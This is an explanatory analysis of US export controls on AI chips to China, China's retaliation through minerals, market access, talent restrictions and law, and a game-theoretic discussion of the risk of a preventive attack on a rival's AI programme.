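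It is also possible to estimate how large a model a company could train while staying just within the limit. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, so 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the theoretical maximum is a reasonable average. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is

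7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took around 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside estimates. A company within the limit could therefore do about a tenth of that training in three months, and would need over two years to do all of it. The leading companies now use far more computing power than GPT-4 needed.

The limit is less severe for an efficient developer. DeepSeek reported that training its 2024 model, V3, took about 2.8 million hours of computing time on chips comparable to the H100. With 758 such chips, the training would have taken about five months. A company could also train with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second, or keep the chips for longer, since the threshold limits computing power at any one time, not the total used.

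A company might also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. It could hardly train one large model that way, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly and the sites would then count as linked. But it could use the chips to answer users' questions, since each site can work alone. The rule should therefore hinder the training of large models more than the use of existing ones.

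### What Congress may add

Congress is close to writing stricter controls into law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that the responsible leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence authorisation act. Both chambers still had to vote on the act, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

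The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The version that a House committee approved in January, by 42 votes to 2, would also let Congress block individual licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sacks, who was still advising Trump then, opposed the bill because it would limit the president's freedom to act. By November the White House was helping to draft it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. If those provisions pass, they may settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority.

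The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over controls on chipmaking tools, then impose the controls on foreign companies whether or not their governments had agreed. An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the current one would require them to get American permission.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The chip industry's main association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate their chips, which weakens that objection.

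### How much gets through

China gets much of its computing power by getting around the controls. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips for another fifth.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two estimates. One started from indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate channels, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other estimated how many dealers sold banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold. The combined total up to the end of 2025 was the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the authorities may have noticed anything from a tenth to four-fifths of the trade.

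Epoch AI puts this at about a third of China's computing power, more than the Institute for Progress's figure of a fifth. Part of the difference may come from what each counts as the total. Epoch AI leaves out rented computing power, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes it and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. 660,000 smuggled chips would be a little under a quarter of that total. Another ChinaTalk analyst got almost the same total by estimating how much computing power China's AI services need, but called this method much less precise.

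The largest alleged case involves the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. Servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025, according to the indictment. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Smaller routes are still open, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that traced chips to China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*).

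The controls still had some effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers may sell in China for one and a half to two times the normal price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could get good chips legally. But the past is a poor guide to what tighter controls would do, because China stayed about half a year behind the United States while getting much of its computing power through the gaps that Washington is now trying to close.

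### What closing the gaps might do

Chinese companies expect the new rule to hurt them. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years and that it would train more of its Qwen models on its own chips. These warnings are more credible because both companies would rather reassure investors, though an executive might still blame Washington for delays that had other causes.

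Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips and income from other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have neither, and they need new models to attract investment. They may find temporary substitutes, perhaps by renting computing power through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan.

Estimates of the value of distillation imply that having four times as many chips would move Chinese developers forward by about six and a half months. If each doubling is worth the same, a rough calculation suggests that losing the rented quarter of their computing power would set them back by a little over a month. Losing the smuggled fifth as well would bring the total setback to nearly three months and their lag to about nine, the figure Ahmed reports as possible.

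This estimate could be too high, because chips already smuggled into China will stay there and the rule still permits some renting. It could also be too low, because leading developers may depend on rented chips much more than the average Chinese user does, and the shortage would grow each year if American supply kept increasing faster.

### How quickly China can replace what it has lost

Opponents and supporters of the controls quote very different figures for China's output. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman warns that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States this year, the equivalent of 62,000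 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

Both could be right, because Huawei makes a lot of chips but they are much less powerful than Nvidia's. If Huawei keeps up its pace, it will ship about 1.1 million chips in 2026. At the top of the Institute's range, each would have about a seventh of the power of a B300. That is consistent with Feith's report that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. However, the shipments suggest that the bottom of the Institute's range is too low.

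Two bottlenecks limit how fast this output can grow. The foundry SMIC makes Huawei's processors, but it has little capacity and can't get the best machines. The memory company CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of what it produces is usable. If CXMT raised that share to three-fifths, it would triple its supply without new machines, so this bottleneck could ease suddenly.

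Forecasts of China's self-sufficiency also seem to differ. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects them to have nearly 90% of the high-end market already in 2026. The two may be counting different chips. Market share is also a poor measure of self-sufficiency, because it rises when imports fall. If China imported nothing and made a thousand chips, its domestic share would be 100%. AI development depends on how much computing power China adds each year, and China is still far behind on that measure.

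### Do the controls slow China or make it self-sufficient?

Supporters of the controls argue that China will buy or make every good chip it can, whatever Washington does. The Institute for Progress reasons in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand even at peak production, so American sales would add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei or doing much to slow the company's progress.

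Opponents reply that a ban gives Chinese companies customers they would not otherwise have won. A former congressman writing in Townhall compares the controls with a law he voted for in 1998, which subjected commercial satellites to the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers learned to build satellites without American parts and advertised that they had done so, and the American industry suffered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said that the restrictions haven't slowed China, though his company has a financial interest in selling chips there.

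There is good evidence that the controls intensified China's efforts. Rhodium Group, which takes the controls' aims seriously, calls it an "uncomfortable truth" that they accelerated the state's campaign for self-reliance. But more effort doesn't necessarily mean more output, and the opponents' argument is much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on tools. A ban on chips creates demand for Huawei's products that a ban on tools prevents it from meeting. Satellite makers in the 2000s could find other suppliers for the parts they needed, but China can't yet do that for the best lithography machines. The satellite precedent is a better warning about America's allies, since Dutch and Japanese toolmakers now have a reason to redesign their machines without American parts.

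Selling China more chips probably would not make it relax, either. Beijing turned away most of the H200s that Washington offered. According to GZERO Media, Chinese companies already depend on American chips, yet China is investing heavily in alternatives. Opponents could argue, probably correctly, that Beijing is so wary because Washington has cut it off before. But a new offer from a government that banned the H20 in April and allowed it in July would not restore Beijing's trust.

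The two sides make different predictions, some of which can be tested soon. If the supporters are right, Chinese developers will release their flagship models later in 2027 and the lag will grow beyond seven months. Huawei will sell everything it makes, even if Nvidia's chips become available again, because production, not demand, limits its sales. If the opponents are right, the lag will hardly change, CXMT and SMIC will overcome their bottlenecks sooner than outsiders expect, and buyers in other countries will start to choose Huawei. By about 2028, China would have a supply that Washington could no longer interrupt.

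Both could also be right. The controls may slow China for two or three years and leave it more independent afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile for Washington depends on when the most important advances in AI arrive. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2029 will accept less leverage in the 2030s in return for a longer lead now, while someone who expects decades of gradual progress should worry more about losing the Chinese market and the influence that came with it.

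The effect of the controls also depends on what Beijing wants from AI. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about being first to human-level AI. A factory robot, for example, doesn't need the largest model. If Chan is right, the controls may hold China back most in the race to human-level AI, which its government isn't especially trying to win.

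## How China retaliates: minerals, market access, talent and law

American developers don't depend on Chinese AI chips, so China has to retaliate in other ways. It can withhold minerals that foreign chip factories need, close its large market to American firms, and stop Chinese researchers and companies from moving abroad. Since 2024 it has used all three measures and passed laws that make them easier to use again.

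Beijing may retaliate to slow American AI, to protect Chinese industry, or to make Washington relax its controls. The best way to distinguish these aims is to ask when Beijing would drop a measure. If it wants Washington to relax its controls, it should stop once Washington does so. If it wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, it should continue until they can compete, whatever Washington does. If it wants to slow American AI, it should choose something American developers can't easily replace and keep withholding it even after Washington relaxes its controls.

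### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common but difficult to extract and separate. China has about 70% of the world's refining capacity, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). Chip factories need rare earths mainly for the magnets in their machines' motors and for some sputtering targets. A sputtering target is a piece of material from which a machine knocks atoms to coat a silicon wafer.

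China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths in April 2025, after Donald Trump announced worldwide tariffs. On 9 October, its Ministry of Commerce extended the controls to five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery technology and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

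The ministry also claimed authority over goods made outside China. From 1 December, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing them if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. A $5,000 target made in Japan would have needed a licence if it contained $5 worth of Chinese rare earths. The same applied to goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Chip and AI components were among the products affected, according to *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation of the main announcement by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

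Much of this copied American practice, since Washington already claimed authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

The ministry said it would normally refuse licences for military uses. It would decide case by case on supplies for research on AI with potential military applications, and on supplies for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the machines and materials used to make either. All leading AI processors are made at well below 14 nanometres, so Beijing could have delayed supplies to any factory that makes them.

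Nobody knows how much this would have slowed chipmaking, because Beijing suspended the rule on foreign-made goods before it took effect. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the ministry predicted a "very limited" effect on supply chains and said it would approve applications that met the requirements. The ministry had an interest in playing the effect down, but a licensing system is milder than a ban. Factories use small amounts of these materials and can keep stocks, so slow approvals might have done little harm for some months. Refusing licenses for a long time could have been much worse, since a factory can't finish a chip if one essential material is missing.

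The controls would have been a clumsy way to slow American AI in particular, because they applied to every country and would have harmed foreign factories that make chips Chinese companies also rely on.

China aimed an earlier ban at the United States alone. It stopped exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the country in December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. The chip and defence industries use these materials, but AI processors are made mostly of silicon, so the ban probably threatened radar and communications equipment more than AI training.

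### From the American ownership rule to the truce

The October controls were part of a quick exchange of threats that ended in a truce:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Washington extends its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists |
| 9 October | Beijing announces the new rare-earth controls |
| 10 October | Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "critical software" |
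| 30 October | Trump and Xi Jinping agree on a truce in Busan, South Korea |
| 7 November | Beijing suspends the October controls until 10 November 2026 |
| 10 November | Washington suspends the ownership rule for a year |

Each government says the other started it. The Chinese ministry complained that within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid, the United States had blacklisted more Chinese firms, adopted an ownership rule that affected thousands of others, and gone ahead with measures against Chinese shipping. It called its response necessary and defensive. The United States says the ownership rule only closed a loophole that let blacklisted companies trade through "legally distinct" subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, treated China's mineral controls as a provocation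 and a test of American resolve.

The ministry had probably prepared its controls before the ownership rule and was waiting for an occasion to use them. It cited the rule as a reason for the controls, and the timing fits, but it could hardly have drafted six detailed announcements from scratch in ten days, most of which fell during a national holiday.

Washington also halved a 20% fentanyl-related tariff and dropped the threatened 100% tariff, and both sides suspended their port fees on each other's ships. Both countries kept their older controls. China still required licences for the seven rare earths it had restricted in April, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). The United States kept its limits on the best chips. Trump told reporters he had discussed Nvidia's chips with Xi, but not the advanced Blackwell models, CNBC reported.

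Beijing suspended the October controls as soon as it got concessions, which is good evidence that it mainly wanted relief. It got Washington to shelve a security rule within six weeks, but it also risked a further 100% tariff that would have badly hurt Chinese exporters. Each government could do enough damage to make the other retreat, but carrying out its threat would also have caused serious damage at home.

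China's threat also weakens with use, because it encourages buyers to look for other suppliers. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. New mines and refineries take years to build, so these deals do little to weaken China's position now.

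The truce didn't remove either threat. On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended its suspension to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)), and Washington did the same with the ownership rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) warns that the rule will come back automatically if the US government does nothing more.

American officials doubt that China is complying with the truce, and complain that rare-earth magnets arrive too slowly and in smaller amounts than they expected. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, regards the extensions as "compliance periods", according to Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*. Beijing could be using slow licensing to keep up some pressure without formally breaking the truce, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary bureaucracy.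 The rules are also a poor guide to actual shipments. Chinese rare-earth exports fell for three months, then rose by 75% between September and October 2025, before the suspension.

### Turning away American chips

China has also restricted imports of the American chips that its developers want. In August 2025 it effectively stopped purchases of Nvidia's H20, shortly after Washington allowed sales to resume. In January 2026, the week Washington cleared the more powerful H200 for sale, Chinese customs told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy it only if necessary. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, at about $27,000 each. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that Reuters' sources didn't know whether Beijing wanted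 to keep the chip out, help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage over Washington.

Beijing's next steps suggest that it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that officials considered requiring H200 buyers to also buy a certain share of Chinese chips. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for answering users' questions. Chinese chips are good enough for that work but much less suitable for training large models. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing was temporarily easing a training bottleneck while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

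Beijing turned away most of the American chips that Washington offered, and relaxed its policy when its own developers ran short. This suggests that it had not been holding out for access to those chips. It may still have hoped to trade permission to buy them for something else, and deliberately vague instructions to companies would make that easier.

The policy is expensive for Chinese developers. In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. A server with eight H200s sold on the unofficial market for more than 6 million yuan, three times the price a year earlier.

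If China has computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, as ChinaTalk estimates, the chips in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to that total. Each doubling of computing power seems to bring a little over three months of progress, so leaving the chips there sets Chinese developers back by almost a month. Losing all the computing power they rent abroad would set them back only slightly more, by a rough estimate.

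The two governments' rules may reinforce each other. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-licensed H200s outside the mainland. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips. Three months later, the United States required licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 H200s provide. A company that kept its chips abroad to satisfy Beijing may therefore need new permission from Washington.

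None of this slows American AI much. Nvidia loses sales, but if it makes fewer chips for China, it can make more for American data centres.

China also opened an antitrust investigation of the American chip company Qualcomm around the time of the mineral controls. Qualcomm is best known for phone chips, so the case was unlikely to affect the training of advanced models. The timing suggests that Beijing wanted something else to bargain with, though the complaint may still have had merit.

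### Keeping researchers and companies at home

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Its parent company started in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for a reported $2 billion, hoping to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January and in March stopped two of its co-founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the purchase. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (NPR's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)).

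Beijing evidently meant the order to be carried out. In August Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and would operate independently. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) adds that Manus planned to delete some users' data from the months since the purchase. A person briefed on the agency's thinking had earlier told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to reverse. On this view, the order was mostly a warning about similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit with Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

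China's claim to authority over Manus, a Singaporean company, depends on where engineers developed the technology. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that the development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale, while The Decoder reports that the core team had moved to Singapore. If The Decoder is right, Beijing is claiming authority even over companies whose founders and engineers have already left China.

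Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus probably slowed Meta a little, since Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. But the simpler explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese industry. It had called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base, an objection that would apply even to a buyer with no hope of catching OpenAI. Beijing reportedly also requires Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get approval before they accept American investment, which mainly deprives Chinese companies of money.

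A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 makes travel bans easier to impose. Officials can stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security (CMS, *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, 2026). Officials can also refuse visas to foreigners on China's sanctions lists.

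American AI depends heavily on researchers from China, so a broad ban on emigration could eventually do it serious harm. This regulation is much narrower because it applies only after a violation, though officials have some freedom to decide what counts as one. It also can't affect researchers already in the United States unless they visit China. The regulation may even backfire. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded from the Manus case that "if you start in China, you stay in China", and ambitious founders who believe him may start their companies elsewhere.

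### Laws that make retaliation routine

China has been building a legal system for retaliation since 2020, when it created a list of "unreliable" foreign companies. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in 2021, lets the government punish people and organisations that help impose foreign sanctions on China. Implementing rules issued in 2025 specify which assets officials can freeze and what kinds of dealings they can forbid.

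In March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on the security of supply chains. In June the Ministry of Commerce set out how it would investigate foreign governments and companies that disrupt those supply chains. Akin Gump's *China’s Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026) shows how this can put companies in an impossible position. Suppose a Dutch supplier stops servicing a Chinese chip factory because of American restrictions:

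1. The factory complains to the ministry, which can also open a case on its own.
2. The ministry examines whether the supplier interrupted normal trade and caused substantial harm or a threat to China's supply chains. It can request documents, hold hearings and inspect sites, even abroad.
3. The supplier can defend itself and ask for an exemption. If it refuses to cooperate, the ministry can decide on the evidence it has.
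4. If the ministry finds against the supplier, it can restrict its trade and investment in China or bar its staff from working there.

If the supplier keeps servicing the factory instead, it may face heavy fines or prosecution in the United States.

A companion decree allows China's Ministry of Justice to forbid compliance with foreign measures it considers improper, and Chinese companies can sue those who comply anyway. In a case that China's highest court published in June, a Singaporean shipping company had refused to deliver goods worth about 5 million yuan because of foreign sanctions on the Chinese sender. A Shanghai court ordered it to pay compensation, although Singaporean law governed the contract. A foreign data-centre operator that cuts off a Chinese customer to comply with American rules might face a similar claim, at least if it has assets in China.

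These laws are mainly a way to win relief from American controls, which they can weaken by making it more expensive for other countries' companies to comply. They give Beijing little leverage over Anthropic, which already refuses Chinese customers, but much more over chip and equipment companies that earn money in China.

Beijing has started to use these powers, though cautiously. It put 67 names on the unreliable-entity list in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). In May 2026 it used its older blocking rules for the first time, prohibiting compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese companies. Its main targets so far have been American defence companies.

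On 5 August 2026 China announced several countermeasures. It tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States, began a security investigation of imported printers and copiers, and banned dealings with a group of American organisations. Zhong and Zhang (2026), in *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, count six organisations, listed for supporting sanctions over Xinjiang, while CMS counts seven and describes them as active in advanced technology. Six is probably right, because it comes from Zhong and Zhang's account of the ministry's own statement.

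The ministry was responding to restrictions by the US telecommunications regulator on Chinese routers, drones, undersea cables and other equipment. The new drone controls could slow production of American military drones that use Chinese parts, but the August measures, which the ministry called "overall restrained", did little to restrict frontier AI.

### The response to the rule of November 2026

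On 16 November the United States restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures "if the US persists". According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "economic coercion" and of interfering in China's normal trade with other countries. Both ministries claimed the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed.

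China was thinking of an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and Beijing let critical minerals flow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes this as a tacit understanding that had helped sustain the truce. American officials could answer that China had already fallen short on magnets. With nothing in writing, neither side could prove the other had broken the bargain first.

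On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The suspension was due to expire on 27 November, so China could have retaliated simply by letting it lapse. It kept its ordinary licensing requirements and its ban on exports to the American military. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods. China called for talks and reserved the right to act.

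China held back partly because retaliation could have made things worse. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) that Beijing needs to stop further export controls, and that bringing back the rare-earth restrictions would destroy the truce. Chinese officials also saw that Trump's government was divided over chips, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with him.

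The rule also affected Chinese AI developers and chipmakers differently. On 17 November shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 6%, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. The Chinese government was already keeping H200s out to help its chipmakers, so it may mind the American rule somewhat less than it says.

The events of November show the limits of China's leverage. Its mineral restrictions led Washington to suspend the ownership rule in 2025 but didn't prevent a new chip rule a year later. Without the threat of such restrictions, though, Washington might have imposed stricter rules. Beijing will have two more chances to act before the American deadline for existing data centres on 17 February. Its suspension of the rare-earth controls ends on 10 January, and its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban ends on 27 January.

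## Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

Export controls and mineral bans slow a rival by withholding what it wants to buy. A state could go further and destroy what the rival already has. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, the former White House official Jacob Stokes considers how the United States should respond if China were about to build AGI first. His options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing Chinese data centres. According to Stokes, quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while bombing would carry the most risk of escalation.

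Beijing's supporters were outraged. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* calls such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and notes that the think tank has long advised the US government. Stokes is outside government, so the report is weak evidence of what Washington plans. But Stokes wants American agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes, which raises the questions of when a government might think an attack worthwhile and how much time it would gain.

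### Prevention and pre-emption

A *preventive attack* is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. A *pre-emptive attack* is a response to an attack that seems about to happen. Bombing enemy aircraft as they prepare to take off is pre-emptive, while bombing the factory where the enemy will build aircraft in three years' time is preventive. A state that attacks preventively could have peace today but fears what its position will be later, whereas a state that pre-empts believes war is coming anyway and wants to strike first.

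Governments have a reason to blur the difference between pre-emptive and preventive attacks, because many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack and very few accept it against a distant one. According to a RAND study of both kinds of attack, American leaders promised after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to strike potential adversaries first, and called this pre-emption. In 2003 they invaded Iraq, even though it was not about to attack the United States.

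Bombing a data centre would be pre-emptive if a rival was about to launch a cyberattack from it, and preventive if the rival was only training a model there that might be dangerous next year. Global Times accuses Stokes's think tank of suggesting a "preemptive strike", but an attack on China before it had AGI would be preventive. The difference would matter less to a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage from its next model within weeks.

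### Why a bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle both could always do better by agreeing to divide whatever they are fighting over. Suppose North and South dispute something worth 1. North would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would do 0.2 worth of damage to each side. North can then expect 0.5 from a war and South 0.1, so any deal that gives North between 0.5 and 0.9 is better for both than fighting.

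In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. First, each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Second, some stakes are hard to divide, though Fearon doubted that this matters often. The third reason, and the most relevant to preventive attack, is the commitment problem, in which the side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep the bargain.

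Suppose South is growing quickly. It would gladly promise to accept today's division for ever, because the promise would protect it while it grows. But North can foresee that South will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and that no court can hold it to its word. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several explanations of war that had seemed unrelated. A rising state can make up for the other's losses with concessions along the way if power shifts slowly, but it has too little to offer if the shift is fast enough.

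A two-period model shows how fast power can shift before the declining state prefers to attack. The stake is worth 1 in each period. North, the declining state, can attack in the first period, and the war would decide who gets the stake in both periods. North wins with probability *p*, and fighting reduces its payoff by *c*. If it waits, its probability of winning falls by *D*. North values the second period *d* times as much as the first.

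If North attacks, it can expect *p*(1 + *d*) − *c*. If it waits, South can offer it at most the whole of today's stake, which is worth 1. Tomorrow's bargain will follow tomorrow's odds, so North's share will then be *p* − *D*. The best peace North can hope for is therefore worth 1 + *d*(*p* − *D*). It attacks if

*p*(1 + *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d*(*p* − *D*),

which simplifies to

*dD* > 1 − *p* + *c*.

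The left side is what North loses by waiting. The right side is the most North can gain from peace, which is the part of today's stake it couldn't have expected to win by fighting, plus the cost of the war it avoids.

With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 1, the results are as follows.

| Fall in North's chance (*D*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of attacking | Best possible peace | North's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
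| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | attack |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | wait |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | wait |

In the first row, North attacks even though South is willing to hand over everything it has to offer today. This can happen even if South isn't hostile, as long as South has no way to stop itself from using its strength later.

In the model, a North with less than an even chance of winning attacks only if it cares much more about the future than about the present. Its chance of winning can't fall below zero, so *D* can't be larger than *p*, and South can therefore always buy it off if both periods count equally. With *p* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2, for example, the future has to count more than twice as much as the present. That is possible with AI, because the second period may stand for all the years after one state gains a decisive advantage.

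### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons make war far more damaging. With *p* = 0.7 and both periods counting equally, North won't attack at any value of *D* if the damage it would suffer from war is 0.4 or more. A nuclear war could destroy its largest cities, which are worth far more than almost anything states argue about.

If the future counts ten times as much as the present, the limit rises from 0.4 to 6.7, so a leader who expects a permanent loss will accept a much more destructive war. A leader who thinks the rival will use AI to destroy the state itself may feel there is little left to lose, and even the prospect of a very destructive war may not deter them. The model suggests that an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI is very unlikely as long as leaders expect AI to bring large but ordinary advantages, but becomes conceivable if they expect the loser to be permanently at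 the winner's mercy.

Nuclear weapons also make *D* smaller. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities keeps much of its bargaining power even if its economy and army fall far behind. Whether it would keep that ability against a rival with superintelligence is disputed.

### When leaders would be tempted

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They ask what would follow politically if progress continues, and leave aside whether it will. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes their four variables:

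- the characteristics of the shift in power that leaders expect;
- the effectiveness of the different ways to prevent it;
- what each of these would cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

The risk of a preventive attack is higher if leaders believe that AGI will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and higher still if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to build AGI to stay ahead. In the model, such leaders expect a large *D* and care a great deal about the second period.

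In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also conclude that a preventive attack seems more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop a rival from getting one.

The model offers a plausible explanation for the finding about monopolies, which may seem backwards because the state without AGI has more to fear. A state that already has AGI probably has a better chance of winning and may expect to suffer less. It has also seen that the technology works. A state about to be left behind would have to attack a stronger rival based on a guess about something that does not exist yet. At present, this should worry China more than the United States, because the United States is more likely to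 be the first with a monopoly to protect.

Most of the four variables do not currently favour an attack. No country has AGI in Burdette and Demelash's sense, and the American lead is six or seven months. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency makes preventive war less likely, but they consider it dangerous because the same leaders may also underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

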